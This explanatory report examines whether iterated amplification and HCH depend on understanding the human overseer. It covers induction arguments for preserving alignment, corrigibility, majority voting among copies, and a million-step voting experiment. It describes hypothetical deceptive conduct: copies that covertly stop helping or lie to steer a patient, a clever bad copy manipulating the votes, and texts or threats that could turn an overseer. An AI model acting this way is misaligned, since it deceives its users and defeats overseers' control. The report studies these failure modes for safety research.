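# Does iterated amplification require understanding how human overseers think?

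## What do iterated amplification and HCH take from the human overseer?

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions that are too hard for one person to answer or grade. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), developed it in the 2010s. A person called the overseer, or H, answers questions with help from several copies of the current AI model, and a new model learns to give the same answers without that help. The overseer then works with copies of the new model, which are better assistants than the old ones, and the cycle repeats.

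Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the trade-off that motivates iterated amplification. A developer can reward a system for results, and the system may then find strategies that no person would have thought of. But any measure of results is only a proxy for what people care about, and a system that optimizes the proxy hard enough can do great harm. Training the system to copy a person is much safer, but the system ends up only about as capable as that person. Iterated amplification trains the model to copy a person who works with AI assistants, and these assistants improve every round.

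If that works, the final model gets most of its good and bad qualities from the overseer. Could any sensible, well-meaning person be the overseer, or does somebody have to know how that person thinks? Some people doubt the method will get far enough for this to matter. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, doubts that its algorithms would work very well, though he wants to keep the idea of an AI that does only what its supervisor would approve of.

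### One round of training

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a concrete training scheme. They write X for the model and Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and several copies of X. A round begins when a question Q reaches H. Instead of answering it, H writes a sub-question Q₁, and a copy of X sends back an answer A₁. H reads that, writes Q₂, and carries on until, after a fixed number k of sub-questions, H writes a final answer A. The record of the whole exchange is

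(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).

This half of the round is amplification. In the other half, distillation, X trains only on the pair (Q, A) from the record, so that next time it can go from the question to the answer in one step.

At the start, the model X answers at random, so the human H ignores it and answers the questions a person can answer alone. X learns to answer those simple questions. With X's help on simple questions, H can then do slightly better on harder ones, and X learns those too. H and X together are always slightly better than X alone, and X keeps learning from their answers.

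Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself to play Go. Its neural network learned to predict the moves that a slow search, guided by the same network, would choose. The search is a fixed algorithm, and the rules of Go determine who has won. In iterated amplification, a person replaces the search, and no set rules determine what counts as a good answer. Christiano and colleagues write that this is only implicit in how the human uses the copies. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Assistants can estimate costs, waiting times and breakdowns, but somebody still has to decide how much a risk or a delay matters, and X is supposed to learn those value judgements too.

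A person could not supply every training example, so a second model, H′, learns from the records to predict what H would ask and conclude, and then stands in for H most of the time. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. X learned them almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. This suggests that a small sample of H's behaviour might be enough. However, H in these experiments was a short program that already contained a correct way of splitting each puzzle, and the researchers say the results do not show whether people can split interesting real questions.

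H′ has to predict how H will react to the sub-answers, and the sub-answers change as X improves, so the researchers must keep collecting fresh records from H. Training needs H's reactions to messages from an increasingly capable machine. Most people have never had to deal with messages like that, so a file of H's ordinary opinions would not be enough.

### HCH, the limit of the process

Let f₀(Q) be the answer the person gives to a question Q when working alone. Let f₁(Q) be their answer when they can send sub-questions to copies of themselves, each of whom works alone. In general, fₙ₊₁(Q) is the person's answer when fₙ answers every sub-question. If distillation were perfect, the first round would produce a model that behaves like f₀, the second a model that behaves like f₁, and so on.

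Suppose a short-sighted man of forty asks f₂ whether he should have laser eye surgery. The person at the top of the tree splits this into three sub-questions: how likely a lasting bad result is for someone with his prescription, how much his daily life would improve, and what the operation would cost him compared with twenty more years of glasses and lenses. Each sub-question goes to a separate copy of her, who works as f₁ and can split it again. The copy who gets the question about bad results asks three more copies which complications last beyond a year and how often, how unpleasant they are to live with, and whether the clinics' own figures can be trusted. These three have nobody below them, so they answer as f₀, from what they know or can look up.

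Suppose they report that the usual lasting complaint is dry eyes, that people who work at screens find this tiring, and that clinics lose touch with unhappy patients who go elsewhere. The copy above them summarizes this as "a small risk, probably understated, mostly of a nuisance". The woman at the top reads that summary alongside the other two answers and writes her advice.

If everyone above the bottom row asks three sub-questions, f₂ needs thirteen people, with one at the top, three in the next row and nine in the bottom row. With ten sub-questions each and ten layers of copies, it would need more than eleven billion. Distillation is included to avoid this, since each round of training runs only one layer of the tree and uses the model in place of the rest.

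Christiano calls the limit, as n grows without end, HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, meaning that a person with access to HCH gives the same answers as HCH. Nobody can build it, since training would reach it only with unlimited data, model capacity and time. The concept is useful because it separates the question of whether the trained model matches the tree of people from the question of whether the tree would be any good even if the match were perfect. The overseer's thinking matters to the second question.

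Even HCH, the idealized version, depends on how the person behaves. If she answers what she can and delegates only smaller questions, every branch eventually ends, and adding layers past a certain depth doesn't change the answer. But if she passes the eye-surgery question on unchanged, each copy of her does the same, and none of them works on it. HCH's answer then only has to equal itself, so any answer fits the definition.

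### What comes from the person

The most obvious contribution is the answers at the bottom of the tree, with whatever knowledge and mistakes they contain.

The way the person splits a question matters at least as much. In the example, nobody asked whether contact lenses carry medical risks. If those risks matter to the decision, adding more copies won't help unless one of them thinks to ask about them. The wording matters too, because a copy knows only what is in the message it receives. The copy judging how unpleasant dry eyes are won't know that the patient is a programmer unless someone further up wrote it down.

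The human also supplies the judgement used to combine the sub-answers. Facts about eyes don't determine how many mornings without glasses make up for a small chance of permanent discomfort, so the person at the top has to decide. Copies lower down make smaller judgements, such as whether "a nuisance" is a fair summary. Ought, a non-profit that studied such trees in practice, warns in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* that one wrong answer in the middle can spoil the result at the top if the people who use that answer are not careful, and that a bad split can do the same.

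The finished model keeps the results of this process but not the steps. According to Christiano and colleagues, the procedure that X learns will generally not mirror the tree, and X may find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They see this as a strength, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. It also means that inspecting the finished model may not reveal the overseer's sub-questions.

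H can be more than one person. Ought gives each worker fifteen minutes and suggests that several workers could share the role of one H, with the first working up to the first sub-question and the next continuing from the notes. H can also be trained for the job and have tools, such as a search engine or written instructions. "The overseer" therefore means whatever fixed arrangement of people and tools supplies the answers. If one untrained person splits questions badly, designers can change the arrangement, provided they know what to change.

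### What the overseer is supposed to preserve

The aim is for the system to be corrigible, which is more modest than expecting the overseer to have perfect values or a correct answer to every moral question. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the word for an AI that helps its user find out whether they built the right system and fix it if they did not, keeps them informed, helps them think more clearly about what they want, and leaves them in control. Other writers often use it more narrowly, for a machine that lets people switch it off. In Christiano's sense, a corrigible adviser in the eye-surgery case would tell the man that the evidence on long-term discomfort is thin. An adviser who had decided that surgery was best for him, and didn't mention dry eyes so that he would agree, would not be corrigible, even if the adviser was right.

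Christiano thinks corrigibility is an easier target than perfect values because a corrigible system tends to correct its own errors. Suppose an assistant has a slightly wrong idea of what its user wants. If it just pursues that idea, the error stays, and may grow when the assistant helps build a successor. A corrigible assistant helps fix the error because the user would want it fixed. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. For amplification, the hope is that even if values drift a little as the tree grows, the tree will keep detecting and correcting the drift as long as it stays corrigible. He admits that the argument is "not at all formal". It also requires corrigibility to survive every round, in the combined system as well as in each copy, and much of the disagreement about overseers is about whether it would.

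### Four things "understanding the overseer" could mean

Saying that a scheme "requires understanding how the overseer thinks" can imply very different amounts of knowledge, so people can easily argue about it without realizing they mean different things. The division below is original to this report.

1. A sample of answers: records of what the person asked and concluded on some number of questions, with no view about why.
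2. Tested properties: evidence that the answers have some feature, such as honesty, across a stated set of inputs.
3. A theory of safe reasoning: an account of which ways of thinking and of splitting tasks keep the whole tree corrigible, and why they do.
4. A mechanistic account: an explanation of how the person's brain produces the answers, good enough to predict them on inputs that nobody has tried.

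Training requires a sample of the overseer's answers because H′ has nothing else to learn from. The dispute is therefore about what else anyone needs.

To get tested properties, someone might ask the overseer the eye-surgery question in two hundred versions, some with a clinic's sales brochure attached, and check whether the advice ever leaves out a known risk. A clean result would be evidence about how the overseer handles those versions and, with the usual statistical caution, others drawn in the same way. It would be much weaker evidence about a brochure written specifically to fool this overseer. Testers can come closer to checking every possible input when there are fewer of them, which is part of the appeal of a "low-bandwidth" overseer, who may see only inputs from a small fixed set.

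A theory of safe reasoning is mostly about methods and might need very little psychology. One of Ought's examples is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" A person can hand 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 to three copies and add up the results. Arithmetic guarantees that the total is right if the parts are right, no matter who works them out or how they think. Splitting "Should I have surgery?" into risk, benefit and cost has no such guarantee. Hubinger expects the alignment of HCH to depend heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow, meaning their rule for what to ask and how to answer. With a theory of safe reasoning, designers would know which policies to teach.

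A mechanistic account is by far the most demanding of the four. It might explain why a certain sort of brochure misleads an otherwise careful person, and so predict failures before anyone runs into them. On its own, it would still not settle how a group of such people, whatever its size, ought to divide up a question. Christiano and colleagues consider it an advantage of their method that training never requires a model of human cognition. They contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. To use that technique on tasks beyond human ability, a developer would need an accurate model of how human thinking falls short, and no one can check such a model against people's true preferences, which no one ever observes directly.

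## Why might the overseer be treated as a black box?

Treating the overseer as a black box means relying on a person's answers without explaining how the person arrives at them. Christiano did something like this before he developed iterated amplification. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he tried to state precisely a goal that a very powerful AI could pursue without terrible results. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a way to find out what is good instead of a description of it.

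*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes the proposal. It describes a mathematical model of one human brain in an environment where it can think about right and wrong for centuries. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) this simulated person finally settles on. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI acts on its best estimate of the result. The description defines one answer, just as "the number of primes with exactly a billion digits" defines a number that nobody has worked out.

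The proposal needs a model of a person but no neuroscience. Christiano's idea was to record what goes into a person and what comes out, then take the simplest model that fits the record. One worry is that minds are fragile, so a model with a small mistake might behave nothing like the person. Christiano thought this made the job easier, because if wrong models quickly make wrong predictions, a record of behaviour will quickly rule them out.

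He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, he was the first to give a precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible. The blog post's objection is that anyone who builds the model makes moral choices along the way. For example, they have to decide whether the simulated person gets hungry, since hungry people are less charitable, but knowing what hunger is like helps people care about others who suffer. They also have to choose whose brain to model, from what age, and for how long. An overseer raises the same difficulty, because even designers who never ask how H thinks have to choose H and decide how much time H gets and what H may look up.

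### From a simulated person to HCH

When Christiano introduced HCH in 2016, he called it his best way so far to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. In HCH, the human consults copies of themselves instead of thinking alone for centuries. Christiano hoped that the systems people could build along these lines would be faithful to that judgment, at least if the human was prudent and wise. He also expected that a more guarded human would make the system safer but less capable.

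The 2012 proposal defines a goal that somebody would still have to train an AI to pursue, whereas amplification is itself a training procedure. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano says that the right goal of this kind might reward all the right behaviour and still give you no information about how the agent would behave.

HCH depends on the overseer, H, only through H's replies. Suppose everything H reads before replying has to fit into 10,000 characters. In principle, someone could then write out an enormous table of every possible text and H's reply to it. Two overseers with the same table would produce the same HCH, even if one thinks in words and the other in pictures. A model that learns the table has copied everything about H that HCH uses, and its algorithm can be completely different from H's.

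This is a good reason to think that nobody needs a theory of H's mind for its own sake. But with a hundred characters to choose from, the number of possible texts about ten thousand characters long has about twenty thousand digits, and any record of H's behaviour covers almost none of them. Anyone who treats H as a black box needs another reason to be confident about how H would respond to the rest.

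### Trusting a toaster

Christiano's reason is that people trust things all the time without a theory of what produced them. He argued this in the comments on Jessica Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017), where another commenter had described two ways to become confident in an AI's reasoning. One is to understand the process well enough, down to its algorithms, to argue that it is correct. The other is to show that it gives much the same results as a group of people thinking under ideal conditions. The commenter thought that the first was impossible for an opaque imitation of a human, and that nobody could collect enough evidence for the second, especially about philosophical questions and rare cases.

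Christiano asked the commenter to imagine an ordinary engineer, less capable than he is in every respect, designing and building a toaster while he watches for tricks. He then checks that it makes toast. He has no philosophical or mathematical understanding of how the engineer came up with the design, but it seems perfectly reasonable to use the toaster. He asked whether a relativity textbook by the same engineer would be any different.

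The commenter replied that we have a lot of experience with toasters and textbooks, and that little in our surroundings exploits their flaws. A textbook might contain a subtle mistake that makes its readers reason badly about a few unusual questions. The mistake would do little harm until a much more intelligent opponent started asking those questions. Christiano would not trust everything that passes a check either, and said that even a correct solution to a logic problem would not seem safe to use if an arbitrarily powerful adversary had produced it.

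The toaster case works partly because the engineer is weaker than the person checking, and partly because a toaster has few ways to influence its owner. H, however, receives messages from an increasingly capable model that could corrupt H's judgement.

Christiano also wants to establish less than the commenter does. He thinks an aligned AI has to be competent and has to help people stay in control while they reflect however they like. It doesn't have to reach the conclusions that people would reach after ideal reflection. Tests can show competence. He also wants to show that the AI's reasoning doesn't introduce optimization for something bad, though he admits that this is hard even to formalize.

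### An induction from one person to a whole system

If H is trustworthy, it would be convenient if that settled the matter for the whole system. The argument that it does is an induction, the kind of proof in which each step passes a property on to the next. Write Xₙ for the model after n rounds of training. Then:

1. X₀ imitates H working alone, and H is aligned, so X₀ is aligned.
2. If Xₙ is aligned, then H working with copies of Xₙ is aligned.
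3. If H working with copies of Xₙ is aligned, then Xₙ₊₁, which learns to give the same answers, is aligned.

It follows that the model is aligned after every round, however capable it becomes. "Aligned" means that the model is trying to do what its users want. No one ever has to explain how H thinks.

The argument works only if H behaves well on every input the tree produces. This is a demanding claim about human reasoning, because the inputs include messages that no person has ever received. Well-behaved parts must also make a well-behaved whole. That is partly a claim about human reasoning, since it depends on how H splits questions and combines the answers, but it also depends on the rules for passing messages. Finally, training must preserve the behaviour, which is mostly a claim about machine learning. Christiano expects this to hold only if H and the copies together are smart enough,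 compared with the model they are training, to supervise it.

Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) accepts the training step for the sake of argument but disputes the idea of "preserving alignment". Systems are usually aligned only on certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter, for example, does what people want as long as it can't influence who sends messages to whom. Armstrong agrees that a procedure could probably keep each new model aligned on the old model's tasks when it is limited to the old model's strategies. But the new model is supposed to do more than the old one, so it has to be aligned on its own tasks with its own strategies, and the induction gives no reason to expect that.

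The base case has the same weakness, because most of what anyone knows about H comes from watching a person with ordinary human powers. People who behave well with those powers may not have faced any serious temptation.

When Armstrong put this to him, Christiano explained that he meant something stronger by "aligned". In his sense, an aligned system takes no unaligned actions and also judges the next, more powerful system in a way that passes on both qualities. This property carries over from round to round by definition, but it requires much more of H, the human who starts the chain. H must be good at judging successors as well as honest and helpful, and a good record as an adviser on eye surgery is little evidence of that skill.

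Small risks also add up. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, and failures are permanent, the chance that the system is still aligned is about 90% after a hundred rounds and 37% after a thousand. Christiano's hope that corrigible systems repair their own errors is therefore very important, because failures that later rounds repair don't accumulate in this way.

### Would the real researchers do any better?

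One argument for imitation doesn't require the induction to be airtight. If today's alignment researchers could plausibly solve the problem given enough time, then a reliable imitation of them that has much more time to work should find a solution too. If the imitation goes wrong because its reasoning is bad, the researchers would probably have gone wrong for the same reason. The black box therefore only has to be as good as the researchers who would otherwise do the work, and we don't have a theory of how they think either.

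I would keep this argument because it sets a fair standard of comparison, but a tree of copies differs from a group of researchers. All its members have the same mind, and the messages between them carry much less than a person remembers from one day to the next. Their shared habits might therefore lead the discussion somewhere no ordinary research group would go. Imitating several people together and giving each of them longer sessions would partly address this by making the tree more like a real research group. They would still lose some time reading what earlier sessions had found, and some intuitions that nobody had written down.

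The argument also covers only imitations. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic studied whether AI agents could do alignment research by training other models to be less deceptive or less inclined to flatter users. Its researchers chose these tasks partly because public benchmarks can measure success on them, which is not true of the harder problem of supervising systems that people can't easily check. An agent that looks for ways to raise a benchmark score is not an imitation of a human researcher, so we can't assume it will notice when a method improves only the score, even if a careful human would.

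### People reason badly about some of the hardest questions

Wei Dai, who wrote the corrigibility post, has questioned whether human reasoning is worth approximating. He points out that people are overconfident about almost everything, including morality, and that experts can be collectively wrong. His example is decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In a well-known puzzle, a very accurate predictor offers you an open box containing a thousand dollars and a closed box. The predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the open one. Most professional decision theorists apparently say that you should take both boxes, since your choice can't change what is already inside. Wei Dai thinks this is a mistake. If H makes it, so will every copy of H, and asking more copies won't correct it.

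Christiano answers that H doesn't have to settle such questions. In *Indirect decision theory*, he writes that he is not yet convinced that people can't delegate decision theory to an AI. In the corrigibility thread, he adds that a successful system has to be able to postpone that kind of thinking. The system can admit that it doesn't know or hand the question to some other process. He is aiming for an AI that can discuss the risk sensibly with people and act reasonably given its limits.

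Wei Dai replied that the system would still have to detect when a problem was beyond its abilities. An overseer who improvises a way to work out what users want has no theory that shows where the method stops working. Christiano agreed that recognizing one's own mistakes may be hard, but he did not think anyone should predict a simple systematic error such as overconfidence.

It is odd to be relaxed about this, since Wei Dai lists overconfidence among human faults. Someone could at least test for it by asking H a few hundred factual questions and comparing how sure H is of each answer with whether it is right. But moral philosophy has no answer key, and a person who knows the limits of their medical knowledge might not know the limits of their moral knowledge. Comparing the system with real researchers weakens the objection, since they have the same faults, but it doesn't show that either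 would get the right answer.

### The same values can lead to different goals

Suppose H is wise and kind. The induction is meant to pass H's good qualities on to HCH, but at most HCH inherits H's values. It needn't inherit H's goals, because what people try to do depends on what they can do. Someone who has never tried to change the outcome of an election might well try after inheriting ten billion dollars, even if their values stayed the same. HCH is H with an enormous number of assistants, so the fact that H would never do something is a weak reason to think HCH would never do it.

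HCH might not even stick to the question. Suppose the man considering eye surgery asks which of two clinics is cheaper. While comparing prices, the copies find that his corneas are too thin for safe surgery at either one. A good adviser would tell him this even though he only asked about prices. But suppose the copies believe that he'll ignore a plain warning, and that a small lie about the prices will keep him away from both clinics. H has never lied to a patient, but has never been this sure of what a lie would achieve. If H would lie under those conditions, a perfect imitation of H will too.

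One response is that developers want HCH to be an early research assistant that works on whatever people give it, not to run the world, so a meek assistant would do. But a real person isn't always meek. If developers want the assistant to stay on task in cases where H wouldn't, they want it to differ from H in those cases, and they can no longer say that it is safe because it copies H. Filtering out answers that stray from the question doesn't solve this, because H still has the same aims and may look for another way to convey the same message.

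The better response is to choose an H who tries to be corrigible, and who would tell the patient the truth and leave the decision to him. A commenter on Armstrong's critique says the scheme was always meant to work this way, with each model learning corrigibility from H. The commenter adds that it won't work if H is a religious fanatic, or if H works out what users want and pursues it without keeping them in control. I think this answers the objection, but it requires H to be more than a decent person with good values. H has to hold back where other decent people would interfere, including in situations that arise only when H has vast resources.

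### Behaviour does not reveal preferences

A mathematical result seems to threaten any attempt to learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two parts. A reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, and stands for what the person wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the policy, and looks for a pair that would produce it:

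p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. They use a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. So behaviour alone can't rule out any hypothesis about what the person wants.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but that doesn't work here. Suppose a man has to choose between surgery and glasses, and he chooses glasses. Here are three simple explanations of his choice:

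| What he wants | How he plans | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses score 1, surgery scores 0 | He picks the highest score | Chooses glasses |
| Glasses score −1, surgery scores 0 | He picks the lowest score | Chooses glasses |
| Everything scores 0 | He chooses glasses regardless | Chooses glasses |

An assistant that believes the first row will recommend glasses, and one that believes the second will recommend surgery. More generally, if a planner and reward function (p, R) explain someone's behaviour, reversing both gives an explanation that is almost exactly as simple, in which the person wants the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that pairs like these three are among the simplest that fit the behaviour, in any reasonable programming language.

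A sensible explanation is probably longer. It might include that the man is frightened of lasers and would be glad afterwards if he had gone through with it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that explanations like this contain a lot of detail about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture with supporting arguments.

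More data won't help, because the problem remains even when the observer knows the person's policy perfectly. The AI could also do very badly, as measured by regret, which is the difference between the value of the best policy for the person's true reward function and the value of the policy the AI follows. Without some assumption about how the person plans, any policy the AI follows has at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward function consistent with the evidence.

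An imitator can avoid these problems because it has to learn π rather than R, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already has π. In all three rows of the table, the man chooses glasses, so a copy of him also chooses glasses, whichever row is true. In the corrigibility thread, Wei Dai quotes Christiano as saying that his scheme has no "explicit dependence on 'human values'".

The problem comes back when a user asks the tree for help and H has to work out what the user wants. Under the theorem, an observer without assumptions can't do this, but H can. People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. A copy of H would use those assumptions without anyone writing them down. So the theorem is, if anything, a reason to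 copy a person's judgement instead of trying to extract their preferences.

It doesn't show that H's assumptions are good, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements differ between cultures, and that people describe even their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also note that researchers often prefer to learn a reward function when a system has to outperform people or work in new environments. Iterated amplification is supposed to do both by combining many imitations, so it avoids the theorem only by relying more heavily on the claim that a system built from well-behaved parts will also behave well.

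### What H has to satisfy

Christiano doesn't think an aligned overseer (H) is enough. "Just because H is aligned doesn't mean the AI they train is aligned," he writes in the corrigibility thread. He adds that people will have to understand what H needs to satisfy and make sure H satisfies it. Even a large organization of aligned members can be unaligned as a whole. He still hopes to show that alignment carries over from one round to the next, but says the argument "isn't trivial".

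Wei Dai asked whether this meant that amplification might preserve alignment together with some as yet unidentified property X. Christiano answered that one could add such a property to the induction, or change how amplification combines the copies. He also hopes to find a small "core" of reasoning that becomes more competent with amplification and never starts to work against the user's control. People might learn this core from humans or build it themselves.

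This requires more than choosing any sensible person as overseer, but much less than a theory of the human mind. In the discussion of Taylor's post, Christiano agrees that nobody can be confident in any alignment scheme without a better understanding of deliberation, but he wants to find out exactly which facts are necessary instead of developing a broad account of good reasoning. He had not found them all by 2018. When Wei Dai asked how an overseer should handle a question about what a user wants, Christiano said he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible.

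## Which human errors survive when many copies check one another?

An obvious precaution against H's mistakes is to give the same question to several copies of H and compare the answers. How well this works depends on the mistake. Suppose H advises a thousand people about eye surgery and forgets to mention dry eyes to two of them, because it was late in the day. Another copy of H given the same two cases will probably remember. But if H has learned a false figure for how often dry eyes become permanent, every other copy has learned it too.

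The forgotten warning is a random error, which H makes on some attempts at a question and not on others. The false figure is a systematic error, which every copy makes on the same input. Designers can reduce random errors while knowing little about H beyond how often it makes them. Systematic errors are a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to treat H as a black box.

### Random errors in a large tree

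Suppose every copy asks ten sub-questions and the tree has six levels below the top. That makes

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111

calls, where a call is one question put to one copy. Suppose also that each call has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, whatever happens in the others. Someone this reliable who answered a question every fifteen minutes, eight hours a day, would go about 85 years between failures. Even so, the chance that at least one call fails is

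1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,111,111 ≈ 0.67.

A careful copy may catch a bad answer from a copy it delegated a question to. Christiano worries more about a copy that stops trying to help, since that copy could word its answer so that nobody notices.

If three copies handle each call and the majority answer is used, a call fails only when at least two copies fail. The probability of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. The chance of any failure in the whole tree falls from 67% to about three in a million, though this takes three times as many calls.

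The three copies have to work from the same sub-questions, though. If each copy splits the question its own way, and every sub-question again goes to three copies that do the same, the tree grows to about 2.3 billion calls.

### How copies can vote when there is no single right answer

Christiano calls this kind of checking reliability amplification. It is harder than error correction in computers, where every working machine produces the same output, so any different output must be a fault. Three good advisers might write different letters to the man considering surgery, and all three might be fine.

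In Christiano's version, three copies discuss the question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then marks all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approval. Suppose each copy has a small chance ε of working against the user. The chance of two bad copies in the same group is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The chance of one bad copy and two good ones is much higher, at about 3ε. If the system simply picked one of the three proposals at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, so the overall risk would be ε, the same as with one copy. The group is therefore safer than a single copy only to the extent that good copies recognize good proposals.

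How well the copies catch one another's errors depends on H, the human being copied. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If H can't tell the bad answer from the others, no voting scheme will get the failure rate below 1%.

On longer tasks, a copy may propose a first step that makes sense only as part of a plan it has in mind. If the group takes that step and the copy then fails, the other two don't know how to continue, so the copies have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry out. Discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent thinking. The copies need to be about equally capable, because a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others can steer them towards whichever of their proposals contains a mistake they can't see, even if it can't get its own proposal accepted.

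Amplification makes failures more common, so voting also has to reduce them enough to compensate. If each call fails with probability ε, a team that makes ten calls fails with probability of about 10ε. Taking a majority of three on each call changes this to about 30ε², which is lower than a single copy's failure rate as long as ε is below one in thirty. This is close to the best case. If good copies often miss a bad proposal, a vote might only halve the failure rate, and it would take four rounds of voting to offset one round of amplification with ten calls. Each vote also leaves the copies less time for the question itself. Christiano thinks it plausible, but not certain, that a system can become more capable and more reliable at the same time.

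### Errors that every copy makes

Let q be the chance that a copy fails on a particular input. A majority of three copies fails on that input with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is smaller than q only when q is below one half.

| One copy fails | A majority of three fails | A majority of three such majorities fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
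| 90% | 97.2% | 99.8% |

If a sales brochure misleads H nine times out of ten, voting among copies of H makes things worse, because the misled copies outvote the few that see through the brochure.

You can't tell from an overall failure rate which row of the table applies. One overseer might have a 0.1% chance of failing on each message, while another always fails on one message in a thousand and never on the rest. Both would fail about ten times in a test of ten thousand different messages. Taking the majority vote of three copies would cut the first overseer's failure rate to about three in a million but leave the second's at one in a thousand.

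Testers could tell random errors from systematic ones by asking the same question many times. This doesn't work well with a person, who will remember the question, but it is easy with H′, the model that stands in for H. The test requires no theory of how H thinks. However, a copy that always gives the same wrong answer looks just like one that always gives the same right answer, unless the tester knows which answer is right.

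### A million steps without a mistake

Language models make it possible to try voting on a very large scale. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, a language model writing out the whole solution by itself usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

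Meyerson and colleagues turned every move into a separate job for a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model. The copy received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the new position, which went to the next copy. For each move, the program kept asking new copies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

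1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose p is 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to about 99.9%. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. The actual system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

The formula assumes that the copies' errors are independent, and the researchers checked whether they were. They noticed that the model tended to ramble when it was confused. Its error rate was around one in a thousand for short answers but about one in ten for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). So the program discarded long answers, along with any in the wrong format, and asked the model again. Long answers were so rare that this hardly changed the average error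 rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two copies were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such moves at most, but there were far more when the program accepted long answers and tried to repair bad formatting.

One move still needed eighteen votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some copies read one list from the wrong end. They treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg when it was at the bottom, and they put disk 13 on that peg, where the top disk was disk 2. Some added disk 13 to one end of the list and some to the other, so the program counted their answers separately even though they made the same illegal move.

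Voting worked despite this shared error because the right answer was still the most common one. For the method to work, Meyerson and colleagues require that copies be likely to find the right answer and that no wrong answer be more likely. If most copies had misread the list, more votes would only have made the wrong move more certain to win.

The puzzle is also much easier to divide than most questions that would reach H. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no copy had to decide how to split the task. In a preliminary experiment, though, copies voted on how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. But multiplication is much easier to check than advice about surgery.

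The researchers suggest wording the question differently for each copy so that the copies are less likely to share errors. With a human overseer, this should help against mistakes that depend on how a list is laid out. It probably won't help against a bad argument, which can be just as misleading when reworded. Discarding strange-looking answers can also miss errors, since a copy that calmly believes something false may give a short, tidy answer.

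### Messages that could turn an overseer

The worst systematic error would be for H to read something and stop working for the user. Text can do this to some people, who have given up their old goals and spent their lives on new ones because of a political or religious book. Developers can choose an H who isn't easily carried away, warn H about attempts to change their values, and collect training examples only while H is in a serious working mood. Limiting H to short messages should also help, since it is much harder to convert someone in 280 characters than in a book. But a short message might only have to make H curious enough to ask for the next one.

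A sensible temperament is less useful against a credible threat. Suppose a copy of H runs a theorem-proving program to look for problems in a model of the world. The program returns a proof that someone will simulate thousands of copies of H and torture them unless H gives a certain answer. H checks the proof carefully and finds no mistake. Being careful doesn't protect H here, because a careful person takes a sound proof seriously. No one has yet found a convincing argument of this kind, so such arguments are presumably rare among the ideas people have explored, but HCH would explore many more.

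There might also be strings of text that mean nothing but still change how a reader behaves, much as flashing lights give some people seizures. Almost all short strings are harmless nonsense, but evolution didn't make human brains secure against all possible texts, and people have read only a tiny fraction of them. A computer program that searched for a string with a particular effect might find one.

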